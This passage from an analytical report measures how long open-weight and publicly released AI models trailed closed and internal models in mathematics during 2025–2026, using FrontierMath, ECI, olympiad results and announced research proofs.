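| ECI of 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 5.0 months |
| ECI of 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | 4.7 months |
| Claude Fable 5's ECI, about five points higher | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | None by 27 July 2026 | Still open |
| 39% on the corrected Tier 4 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025, or an earlier model | Kimi K3, 27 July 2026 | At least 7.5 months |
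| GPT-5.2 Pro's score on FrontierMath | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025, or an earlier model | None by 27 July 2026 | More than 7.5 months |
| Close to 90% on the corrected Tier 4 | An OpenAI or Anthropic model, by July 2026 | None by 27 July 2026 | Still open |

The release dates up to April 2026 and the scores in the top two rows come from Epoch AI's May data. The next two rows use Epoch AI's September scores. Fable 5's release date follows from scaling01's count of 37 days between its release and Kimi K3's. The first three rows each show the lag at the open-weight model's own level.

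The lags in months in the two FrontierMath rows depend on two assumptions. The first is that GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over Kimi K3 holds on Tier 4, which is uncertain because scaling01 does not separate the tiers. The second is that no earlier open-weight model had reached 39%. This seems likely because Kimi K3 was well ahead of earlier open-weight models on general measures, but if one of them had reached 39%, the lag would be shorter.

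On the general index, the lag shrank slightly with each new Kimi model, from 5.7 months to 4.7, but in mathematics it did not shrink. The mathematics lag was about seven months at the turn of the year and at least seven and a half in late July, although the earlier figure comes from Tiers 1–3 and the later one mainly from Tier 4. By the summer, it was about three months longer than the general lag. In October, Epoch AI estimated a similar lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

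### Less computing power

Developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the leading developers of closed models. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Less computing power limits how many experiments a company can run and how large a model it can train.

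The computation used to train individual models only partly supports this explanation. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.2 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about 16 times as many. GPT-5 scored 3.5 ECI points higher. But xAI's closed Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 120 times as many as DeepSeek-V3.2, and scored only one point higher. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but an error large enough to erase a 120-fold difference is implausible, so the size of the final training run cannot be the only factor.

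Epoch AI puts more weight on a company's whole computing budget, because most of that budget goes to experiments. A company with ten times the budget can try more ideas and test whether they still work at large scale. This would explain why both the difference in computing power and the general lag have stayed roughly constant. It does not explain why the lag is longer in mathematics, unless progress on hard mathematics depends more on experiments than progress in other subjects.

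A shortage of parameters is also an unlikely cause. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. scaling01 estimates that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have around 1.5 trillion each, based on a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor. If that estimate is right, Kimi K3 is larger than some of the closed models it competes with.

Smaller budgets matter less if a company can copy what the leaders have discovered. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies followed within months, some using several times less training computation. But Epoch AI points out that a company that understood a rival's method on the day of release would still need to train a new model, which might take three months. Training alone would account for much of the general lag of four to six months.

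### Training on a stronger model's outputs

AI companies use "distillation" to mean training a model on text written by a stronger model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation lets a company reach a given level of general ability with several times less computation, but doubts that this makes up for a tenfold computing disadvantage.

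Distillation by itself would shorten the lag. But if it passes on easy skills better than hard ones, it could also explain why the lag is short in some subjects and long in others. Some evidence comes from an experiment in which DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 reasoning model to train smaller Qwen models, then tested them on MATH, a set of contest problems, and on AIME, a harder American qualifying exam.

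| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only 70% of its score on AIME. The smallest model kept 86% on MATH and 36% on AIME. If the same happens in larger models, distillation would produce the near-equal contest scores and wide FrontierMath gap seen in 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason Kimi K3 failed the hardest levels of a hacking test.

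However, the experiment is only a loose guide to Kimi K3. The Qwen models were all smaller than R1, and the smaller ones lost more, so the losses may have been due to size, and Kimi K3 is not a small model. Distillation alone also rarely gives a model broad reasoning ability, so Kimi K3's developers probably had to train it on its own trial and error as well.

The choice of teacher model may also matter. Most earlier Claude models were weaker at mathematics than their general scores would suggest, so a company that trained on Claude's outputs would gain more in coding than in mathematics. That matches Kimi K3's profile, but the evidence is circumstantial because nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of the training data came from Claude.

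Distillation also requires access to the stronger model, so Moonshot could not have trained on the outputs of a model that OpenAI or Anthropic had kept internal. If closed developers withhold their best mathematical models for longer, open-weight developers will have weaker models to distill from.

### Does each new training method reopen the gap?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer finds a new way to train models and jumps ahead, then others work out the method and catch up. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic work. For each era, they measured how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that started it. OpenAI's o1-preview started the reasoning era in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek R1 matched it after 8.5 months. Claude Opus 4.5 started the agentic era in November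 2025, and Kimi K2.6 matched it after 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

The trend is fragile because it is drawn from only three eras. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the agentic tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the catch-up time is measured against GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, it fell by about 30% between the last two eras rather than by nearly half.

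The theory is also hard to apply to mathematics. The four benchmarks for the agentic era cover software engineering, web research and other office work, but none covers mathematics. If reasoning models opened the gap in mathematics in 2024, the theory predicts that the lag on FrontierMath should have been shrinking by 2026, but it was about as long that July as at the start of the year. Closed developers may have found newer methods that help with mathematics in particular, which would have reopened the gap, but they publish too little about their training for outsiders to check.

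Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the current leader. When the updated R1 matched o1-preview in May 2025, OpenAI had already been selling o3 for six weeks.

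## How long after internal models did released and open-weight models reach olympiad gold?

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) allows a cleaner comparison, because internal, closed and open-weight models have all reached the same mark on the same problems, on publicly known dates. In July 2025 two internal systems reached the gold-medal mark of 35 points out of 42. A closed model already on sale reached it within days, but only inside a scaffold built by outside researchers. An open-weight model reached it 131 days after the first internal result was announced. By the next contest, in July 2026, models from all three groups could reach gold.

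### The internal results of July 2025

OpenAI announced its score on 19 July 2025. Google DeepMind announced one on 21 July for an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. Each system solved five of the six problems, for 35 points.

OpenAI did not enter the competition. It ran its model on the published problems under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet or other tools, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Three former IMO medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI and had to agree on every mark. The IMO coordinators who mark the students' papers graded Google's proofs, and Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that they applied the same criteria as for the students. Google had also given Gemini a collection of high-quality solutions and added general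 hints on olympiad problems to its instructions, according to a company statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.

Official grading is stronger evidence than a company's own panel, but in 2025 AI entries were graded less formally than students' work. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark proofs on the spot. Students' marks come from confidential marking schemes and discussion among coordinators and team leaders, but there were no formal rules for AI entries. Both companies published their proofs, so any mathematician could check them. However, Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* notes that the organisers could not confirm how much computing power the systems had used or whether people had intervened.

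Publicly available models scored far lower. MathArena, an academic project that tests models on new contests, gave the 2025 problems to models released beforehand. For each attempt, a model wrote 32 candidate solutions and compared them to choose one, which human judges then graded. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 13 points over four attempts at each problem, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. The internal systems scored 22 points higher, a gap worth about three problems.

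That average understates what Gemini 2.5 Pro could do. If only the best of its four attempts at each problem counts, it completely solved one problem of moderate difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* cites this result in arguing that released models already had much of what gold required. MathArena's rules for proofs are also strict. Its instructions for two later university contests, reproduced in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), warn of an immediate zero for using any result too advanced for school or early university courses.

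### Google's staged release

Google planned to give a version of its system to trusted testers, including mathematicians, and then to subscribers to AI Ultra, its most expensive plan. It released the subscribers' version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, on 1 August 2025, 11 days after its announcement.

The version of Gemini that Google released to subscribers on 1 August answered much faster than the system that had won gold, which spent hours on a problem. In Google's own tests, the released version scored about 61% on the same olympiad paper, or roughly 25 points, which is bronze level. In mid-September, *Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) still described what subscribers had as a "lightweight version". Counting 1 August as the release date of Google's olympiad system would give a lag of 11 days, but for a product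 that scored about ten points lower.

OpenAI had no comparable product, and when it announced its score, it said it did not plan to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. GPT-5, which it released on 7 August, scored 16 points (38%) on the 2025 paper without a special scaffold.

With a scaffold, however, a released model could reach gold almost at once. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang built a pipeline in which a model writes a solution, looks for errors, and rewrites the solution until it passes repeated checks. They posted their first version on 21 July 2025, the day of Google's announcement. It solved five of the six problems using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been on sale before the contest began and had averaged 13 points in MathArena's evaluation. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites the pipeline as proof that models already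 available to the public could reach the gold-medal level. However, no contest official graded its proofs, and few subscribers could have built the pipeline themselves.

It took longer for a closed product to reach gold without an outsider's scaffold. On 12 February 2026, 208 days after OpenAI's announcement, Google released an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think to Ultra subscribers and reported gold-level performance on the 2025 paper. This lag is best treated as an upper limit, since an earlier product may have been good enough but never properly tested.

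### How DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold with open weights

DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November 2025. It designed the system to address a difficulty in training models on proofs. Many olympiad problems ask only for a proof, so they have no numerical answer for a program to check.

DeepSeek therefore first trained a verifier, a model that lists a proof's flaws and scores it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor gaps or 0 if it has a fatal error. A verifier trained only to predict the score could learn to invent flaws, because it would be rewarded for giving a bad proof a low score even if its reasons were wrong. To prevent this, DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws are real.

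The generator, which writes the proofs, learned from the verifier's scores. It also had to assess its own proof, and about a quarter of its reward depended on that assessment. Reporting a gap could bring a higher reward than presenting the same flawed proof as complete, so training encouraged the generator to find and repair errors before finishing.

Much of the olympiad score came from computation during the test. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, making 4,096 checks in the first round alone. It then paired the highest-scoring proofs with the verifier's criticisms and wrote improved versions. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Repeating the result therefore required a computing cluster as well as the publicly available weights.

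Run this way, the system solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems. It also reached gold level on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. The best human score on the Putnam that year was 90. Solutions to all three exams were online months before the release, and no contest official graded the proofs. The Putnam score is a more doubtful measure of ability on new problems because that exam was almost a year old.

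*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) also reports results without the repeated rewriting. On DeepSeek's own set of contest-style problems, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in algebra, geometry, number theory, combinatorics and inequalities. However, DeepSeek graded the solutions with the same verifier that had supplied the reward in the model's training, which gave its model an advantage.

| Model or system | Date | Days after 19 July 2025 | Result on the 2025 paper |
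|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal model | 19 July 2025 | 0 | 35 points, gold |
| Google's internal Deep Think | 21 July 2025 | 2 | 35 points, gold |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's pipeline | 21 July 2025 | 2 | Five problems solved, gold level |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for subscribers | 1 August 2025 | 13 | About 25 points, bronze level |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, open weights | 27 November 2025 | 131 | Five problems solved, gold level |
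| Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think for subscribers | 12 February 2026 | 208 | Gold level |

If scaffolds count, the release lag was two days and the open-weight lag was 129 days. If a closed model must reach gold as sold by its developer, the release lag was up to 208 days, and the open-weight model, DeepSeekMath-V2, may have arrived 77 days before the closed one. Counting scaffolds is fairer to the closed models, because DeepSeekMath-V2 also needed an elaborate search. Excluding them is closer to what a paying customer without programming skills could get.

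The 131-day gap between internal and open-weight gold is also a minimum, because the internal systems may have been capable of gold before the contest. Google had already reported strong results on the USA Mathematical Olympiad for a version of Deep Think in May 2025.

The lag had been much longer for silver. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, earned silver with 28 points on that year's olympiad problems. People first translated the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, no released model in MathArena's test could earn even bronze on the new problems without a more elaborate scaffold.

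### Was any gap left in July 2026?

The 2026 olympiad ended in Shanghai on 20 July, and a gold medal required 29 points. Two days later, Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote, had scored all 42 points. The model was still in beta, and the company promised to publish it as open source "in the near future" but gave no date.

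RedNote had entered the model officially. According to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and they had a time limit for submitting answers. RedNote said that the rules banned human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the proofs. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its system, Celia. Seven of the 666 students got perfect scores.

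Released closed models did just as well. The coding-tool company Cline gave the problems to eight models and reported the results in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Claude Fable 5 scored 41. AI models graded the proofs blind, and Cline kept each model's best score from several attempts at each problem.

Two other tests support the top scores. In *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 completed the contest both in Anthropic's own coding agent and in a separate scaffold, AutoFyn. The marking was harsher than at the olympiad, with seven points for a complete proof and zero if any essential step was missing. A rival model audited each proof, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that an agent workflow built on GPT-5.6 solved formal versions of all six problems, which leaves little room for lenient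 grading.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 in June, before the contest. No internal model could have scored above 42, the maximum, so the 2026 olympiad could not show a release lag.

| System | Access | Score out of 42 | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| dots-note-3.0 | Beta, weights promised | 42 | IMO organisers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 42 | AI models, for Cline |
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 41 | AI models, for Cline |
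| Kimi K3 | Open-weight from 27 July | 35 | AI models, for Cline |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system | One of three models already open, the others published later | 30 | IMO graders |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 30 | AI models, for Cline |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 21 | AI models, for Cline |
| GLM-5.2 in AutoFyn | Open-weight model in a scaffold | 32 on average | AI audits reviewed by medallists |

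NVIDIA's score of 30 is the only open-weight result that official graders confirmed. Moshkov and colleagues, who built the system, used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra in a search modelled on DeepSeek's. The first round produced 384 proofs for each problem, and the system accepted a proof only if 16 separate checks all gave it full marks. The graders awarded full marks on four problems, for 28 points, and one point each on Problems 3 and 6, which took the total past the gold mark of 29. The whole run took about 4,800 GPU-hours.

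Strictly, part of this system was internal on the day. NVIDIA had made one of its three versions generally available, but published the two specialised ones afterwards, along with their training data and code. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, is therefore better evidence that open-weight models had already reached gold level. Changing only the scaffold raised its average from 20.7 points in Z.ai's own coding agent, almost exactly what Cline found, to 32.0 in AutoFyn.

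The gold-level results are less certain for the three models that scored 30 in Cline's test. NVIDIA's internal verifier and a separate panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 both gave the Nemotron proofs about 32 points, two more than the official result. If Cline's graders overscored by as much, a score of 30 would fall below gold once corrected. Those graders came from the same three companies as NVIDIA's panel and included two of the same models, although they had a marking guide and reference solutions, which NVIDIA's panel lacked.

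Any remaining gap was between gold and a perfect score. In Cline's test, Kimi K3 lost three points on Problem 2 and four on Problem 6. But GMA News reports that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, got a perfect 42 from the same model in an informal trial, so the seven-point gap may come from the number of attempts or the choice of grader. Models below the frontier had a clear limit, as none of their 18 agent runs in the AutoFyn tests solved Problem 3 with any scaffold.

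### What six problems can measure

An olympiad has too few problems to separate models of similar ability. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving each of five problems and no chance at the sixth. It would solve all five, and so reach a gold cutoff of 35 points, only 59% of the time. If its developer's next model arrives four months later, bad luck on one problem could add four months to the measured lag.

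The gold mark changes with the students' scores, because gold medals go to roughly the top twelfth of contestants. A score of 30 won gold in 2026 but would have won silver in 2025. In 2025, 46 students scored exactly 35, and the organisers had to give all of them gold or none. If they had chosen none, OpenAI and Google would have announced silver for the same proofs. The mark of 35 also suited AI unusually well, since five of the problems were fairly easy by olympiad standards and the sixth was very hard.

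A pass mark also hides most of the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash both reached gold in Cline's test, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem, while DeepSeek V4 Flash solved three and got its other nine points from partial credit. Under AutoFyn's all-or-nothing marking, DeepSeek V4 Flash would have scored 21 points.

The gap is much wider in other mathematics. In Cline's test, Kimi K3 earned 83% of the olympiad marks, against 100% for the best closed model. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath that same summer, it scored less than half as much as the leaders. Its lag on Tier 4 was probably also longer than the roughly four months open-weight models had taken to match an internal system at the olympiad.

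Olympiad problems are also easier to train for than research problems. To build one of its specialised models, NVIDIA took 15,879 difficult problems from Art of Problem Solving, a public website for students who enter maths contests. It had DeepSeek V4 Pro write, criticise and repair proofs for them, which produced about 415,000 training examples. FrontierMath has no such public archive because nearly all of its problems are unpublished.

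## How far ahead are internal models in research mathematics?

By September 2026, a better model had almost no room to improve on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 score as 97.6%. That is 40 of the 41 unpublished problems, so a stronger internal model could have solved at most one more. Unsolved research problems don't have this limit, and OpenAI and Anthropic have announced solutions to them during much of 2026, using models that nobody else can run.

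OpenAI released Astra about a month after announcing ten results from an internal version. Astra's successor solved the Navier–Stokes problem and still appeared to be unreleased on 5 December, 88 days after the solution was announced. It is harder to say how much better the internal models are, because almost nobody has tried released models on the same problems under the same conditions.

### What the unreleased models proved

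In February OpenAI spent a week on the ten research problems of First Proof's pilot round and solved five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the effort a "chaotic sprint". OpenAI's staff gave the model no proof strategies, but experts reviewed the answers and asked it to expand some of them.

The first result to impress many mathematicians came on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős had proposed a limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements that exceed it. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model.

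On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, this time from an internal version of Astra. Nobody had made progress on the main question behind each result for at least a decade. All ten have Lean proofs.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | Equal spheres can fill less of high-dimensional space than earlier upper bounds allowed. |
| Codes | New bounds, exponentially better than the old ones, limit how many strings of 0s and 1s can all differ from one another in at least a given number of places. |
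| Group theory | Some groups are not "sofic", which means that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate them. |
| Operator algebras | Some groups that Alain Connes conjectured to be determined by their von Neumann algebras are not. |
| Circuit complexity | Any arithmetic formula for the permanent, a relative of the determinant, of an n × n matrix has a size of at least about n⁴/log n. |
| Quantum games | If two players cannot be sure of winning a game, their chance of winning many simultaneous copies falls exponentially, even if they share entangled particles. |
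| Lattices | Finding a lattice point that is even roughly the closest to a given point is computationally hard. |
| Convex geometry | The result gives, for every dimension, the largest volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is its only interior lattice point. |
| Ramsey theory | The number of points needed to force a one-coloured triangle grows faster than exponentially with the number of colours. |
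| Graph theory | Two of Erdős's questions about how many edges a graph can have without containing certain smaller graphs now have answers. |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that it can. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unbounded speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The company described the model behind the proof as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". While working on the proof, the model also proved that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without an outside force.

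The 722 manuscripts of 6 October came from the same model. In the best known of the theorems, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which puts the limit at 1/2. Mathematicians could previously exclude zeros only from a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The theorem implies that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8).

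Another paper proves that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This extends a 1970 result about solutions in whole numbers. The proof depends on two other papers in the release, so an error in either would undermine it too. The model also proved the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, for a family of geometric spaces called CM abelian varieties. The catalogue in *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) includes a method for multiplying n × n matrices in about n^(9/4) steps.

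The October papers vary more than those of August. According to OpenAI's own breakdown, reported in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63% of the 372 families of results (about 234) are full solutions and another 27% are solutions of special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% (about 156). By 10 October, four days after publication, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on that scale normal in frontier mathematics. They also note that nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements match the original problems.

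Anthropic's unreleased models have produced results of similar importance. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each on three variables. The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any exponential function of the number of variables, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI released its own refutation on 26 October, so on this problem at least, neither company's internal model was far ahead of the other's.

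On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal Claude model constructed a bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero subspace and the whole space.

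### How long the public has waited

| Result | Found | Announced | Same or equal model public | Release lag, from announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture | Before 20 May | 20 May | 3 September, if the model was Astra | 106 days, if the model was Astra |
| Ten results from internal Astra | Before 1 August | 1 August | 3 September | 33 days |
| Navier–Stokes | 5 September | 8 September | None identified by 5 December | At least 88 days |
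| 372 families of results | By 6 October | 6 October | None identified by 5 December | At least 60 days |
| 3-SAT | 16 October | Later in October | 9 November, if the model became Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown |
| Invariant subspace problem | Before 2 December | 2 December | None identified by 5 December | At least 3 days |

The table has six rows but far fewer independent measurements, because the lags for all results from one model end when that model is released. The Navier–Stokes proof and the October papers came from the same model, so a single release would end both lags.

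Astra is the only case in which the start and end of the lag are both reasonably clear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model went first to a limited set of organisations and would reach paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the following days, so the lag for an ordinary subscriber was slightly longer than 33 days.

The starting date is less certain, because OpenAI has not disclosed when Astra found the ten proofs, but it then had to turn them into a 249-page manuscript and formalise each one. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its next major model Astra* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was already demonstrating the model to politicians in Washington by the end of July. *突发！OpenAI下一代AI攻克10项菲尔兹奖级难题* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, also credits Astra with the May disproof, which OpenAI attributes only to "an unreleased model". If 新智元 is right, some version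 of Astra existed at least three and a half months before its release, although the May version may have been weaker than the one that produced the August results.

The gap for the Navier–Stokes model has a well-documented start but no end date. OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, launched its agents on 1 September and had the proof on 5 September. The model therefore reached that level between 91 and 99 days before 5 December. Counting from the announcement instead gives 88 days.

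Each of these figures is a minimum for the lag, because the model was still unreleased when the count stopped. If OpenAI releases it in March 2027, the lag will have been about six months. Treating the 88 days as the full lag would make the average too low, and leaving the case out would base the average almost entirely on Astra's 33 days.

The 88 days are a lower bound only if no released model already matches the one that solved Navier–Stokes. The obvious candidate is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November and presents as a model for professional work. The section headings on its launch page cover documents, computer use, coding and cybersecurity, but not mathematics. If Astra were the model behind OpenAI's most famous result, the company would probably mention it. As of 6 October, OpenAI was still working towards releasing the Navier–Stokes model.

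GPT-6.2 Astra could share some of its training with the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes announcement, and Claude Fable 5.2 could be as good at mathematics as that model without anyone having shown it. Fable 5.2 came out 62 days after the announcement, so if it is as good, the lag ended with its release. The lag for the 3-SAT result is also uncertain, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 only 24 days after its internal model found the algorithm, and the two may be the same model.

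The release of GPT-6 Astra also shows that a public release doesn't close the gap when the developer already has a better model internally. When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, agents running on Astra's successor had been working on the Millennium problems for two days. Subscribers now had the model that had been OpenAI's best in early August, but the successor was about to produce the Navier–Stokes proof.

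### Have released models tried the same problems?

The most direct comparison is a chart OpenAI published with the Navier–Stokes proof, comparing its internal model with Astra on a selected set of open problems. The internal model solved up to about 48% of them, nearly three times Astra's best result, according to 第一财经's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026), which puts Astra's best at about 16%.

The ratio depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Leech and colleagues put the earlier success rate at 45%, but point out that the internal model did much worse on the larger October set, with 372 results from about 4,000 problems, or 9%. It fully solved about 6% of the problems.

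The chart allows a rough estimate of Astra's score on those 4,000 October problems. The internal model's 48% success rate on the chart means odds of about 0.92 to 1, and Astra's 16% means 0.19 to 1, so the internal model's odds were almost five times as good. If the same advantage held on the October problems, Astra would have produced results on about 2% of them, or roughly 80, compared with the internal model's 372. The internal model's lead would then be more than fourfold, up from threefold on the chart, without any change in either model. The estimate is rough because it assumes that both sets test the same ability and because the internal model's 9% on the October problems includes partial results.

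Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős is the only one of these comparisons that an outsider controlled. Five AI models each had one attempt at the same 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3%), and the other four resolved none. With only two successes, Astra's true rate could be from under 1% to about 10%. That range includes the internal model's October rate, so the two rates cannot establish a gap even if the problems were equally hard.

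Thomas Bloom's selection of Erdős problems would probably make Astra look weaker than a selection he had made in April. He picked the most interesting and apparently difficult problems that were still open in August. By then, OpenAI's internal models had already solved several famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, and OpenAI had probably tried Astra on some of the others and failed.

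One problem appears both in Epoch AI's test and in the October papers in Fortnow's catalogue. It asks how many colours are needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians knew that the answer was five, six or seven, and Epoch AI included a separate conjecture for each value. One of the October papers rules out five, and a model that found and formalised this proof would have scored a point on Epoch AI's test. OpenAI published the result as new in October, so GPT-6 Astra had almost certainly failed to find it a month earlier. But Epoch AI also required a full Lean proof within the budget, so the internal model may have had the easier task.

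First Proof allows a looser comparison. In its second round, released and academic systems earned at least one passing grade on seven of ten new problems. Together, they did at least as well as OpenAI had done internally months earlier, in February, but the problems were different and four systems tried each one.

### What experts achieved with released models

Released models have also contributed to major results when mathematicians worked with them. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture held that a polynomial map with a constant, non-zero Jacobian determinant must have a polynomial inverse. Alpöge said he found the counterexample with Claude Fable 5, which was already on sale. He presented it 13 days before OpenAI announced the ten results from its internal model Astra. In August,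 thezvi wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that nobody knew how much better Astra was at mathematics than Fable and Sol.

Alpöge also worked with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University on the breakdown of fluid equations. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they spent almost a year on the problem and extensively used Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. Their breakthrough came on 15 August, three weeks before OpenAI's. They proved that the Euler equations can break down under an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledges that they proved this first.

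The two efforts are a rare case of released and internal models working on related problems in the same month. The internal model went further and took much less time. Nearly 100 of its agents solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours, and about 10,000 then solved Navier–Stokes. This comparison does not separate the effect of a better model from that of more computing power. It is still encouraging for mathematicians, because two experts using commercially available models reached a related theorem first.

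OpenAI's effort was not a clean test either. It started after the company's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and people are more likely to attack a problem they believe is solvable. OpenAI's staff also steered the search by moving agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, giving them the Euler solution and passing useful ideas between groups. According to Buckmaster's account in Scientific American, OpenAI turned to versions of the problem with an outside force only after it learned of the pair's work, but OpenAI says it had assigned separate groups of agents to all four official versions, including those with a force.

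Checking a result is much easier than reproducing the search for it. GPT-6 Astra, which was then being released to the public, formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean in 17 hours, though it may have been unable to discover the proof itself. Outsiders have also rerun the Lean check of the zeta function theorem. The theorem's formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so a mistranslation is unlikely. This is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't show how many attempts the model needed or whether a released model could have found the proof.

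Outside mathematicians substantially strengthened the unit distance result within weeks, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers had posted simpler refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. If a short proof could have been found earlier, the internal model's advantage may have been partly that someone had used it on the problem. But improving a known argument is easier than finding the first one, so these quick improvements don't prove that a released model would have succeeded.

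### How selection distorts the record

OpenAI called its August results "a selection" and did not disclose how many problems Astra had failed to solve. Noam Brown, who helped create the company's reasoning models, confirmed that OpenAI had tried other problems, according to 新智元. He said that it had not yet solved any of the Millennium problems. Five weeks later, OpenAI tried its new model on all the Millennium problems that were still open and announced a solution to one, Navier–Stokes. It did not fully test the model on the others, because it reassigned their agents once Navier–Stokes looked promising.

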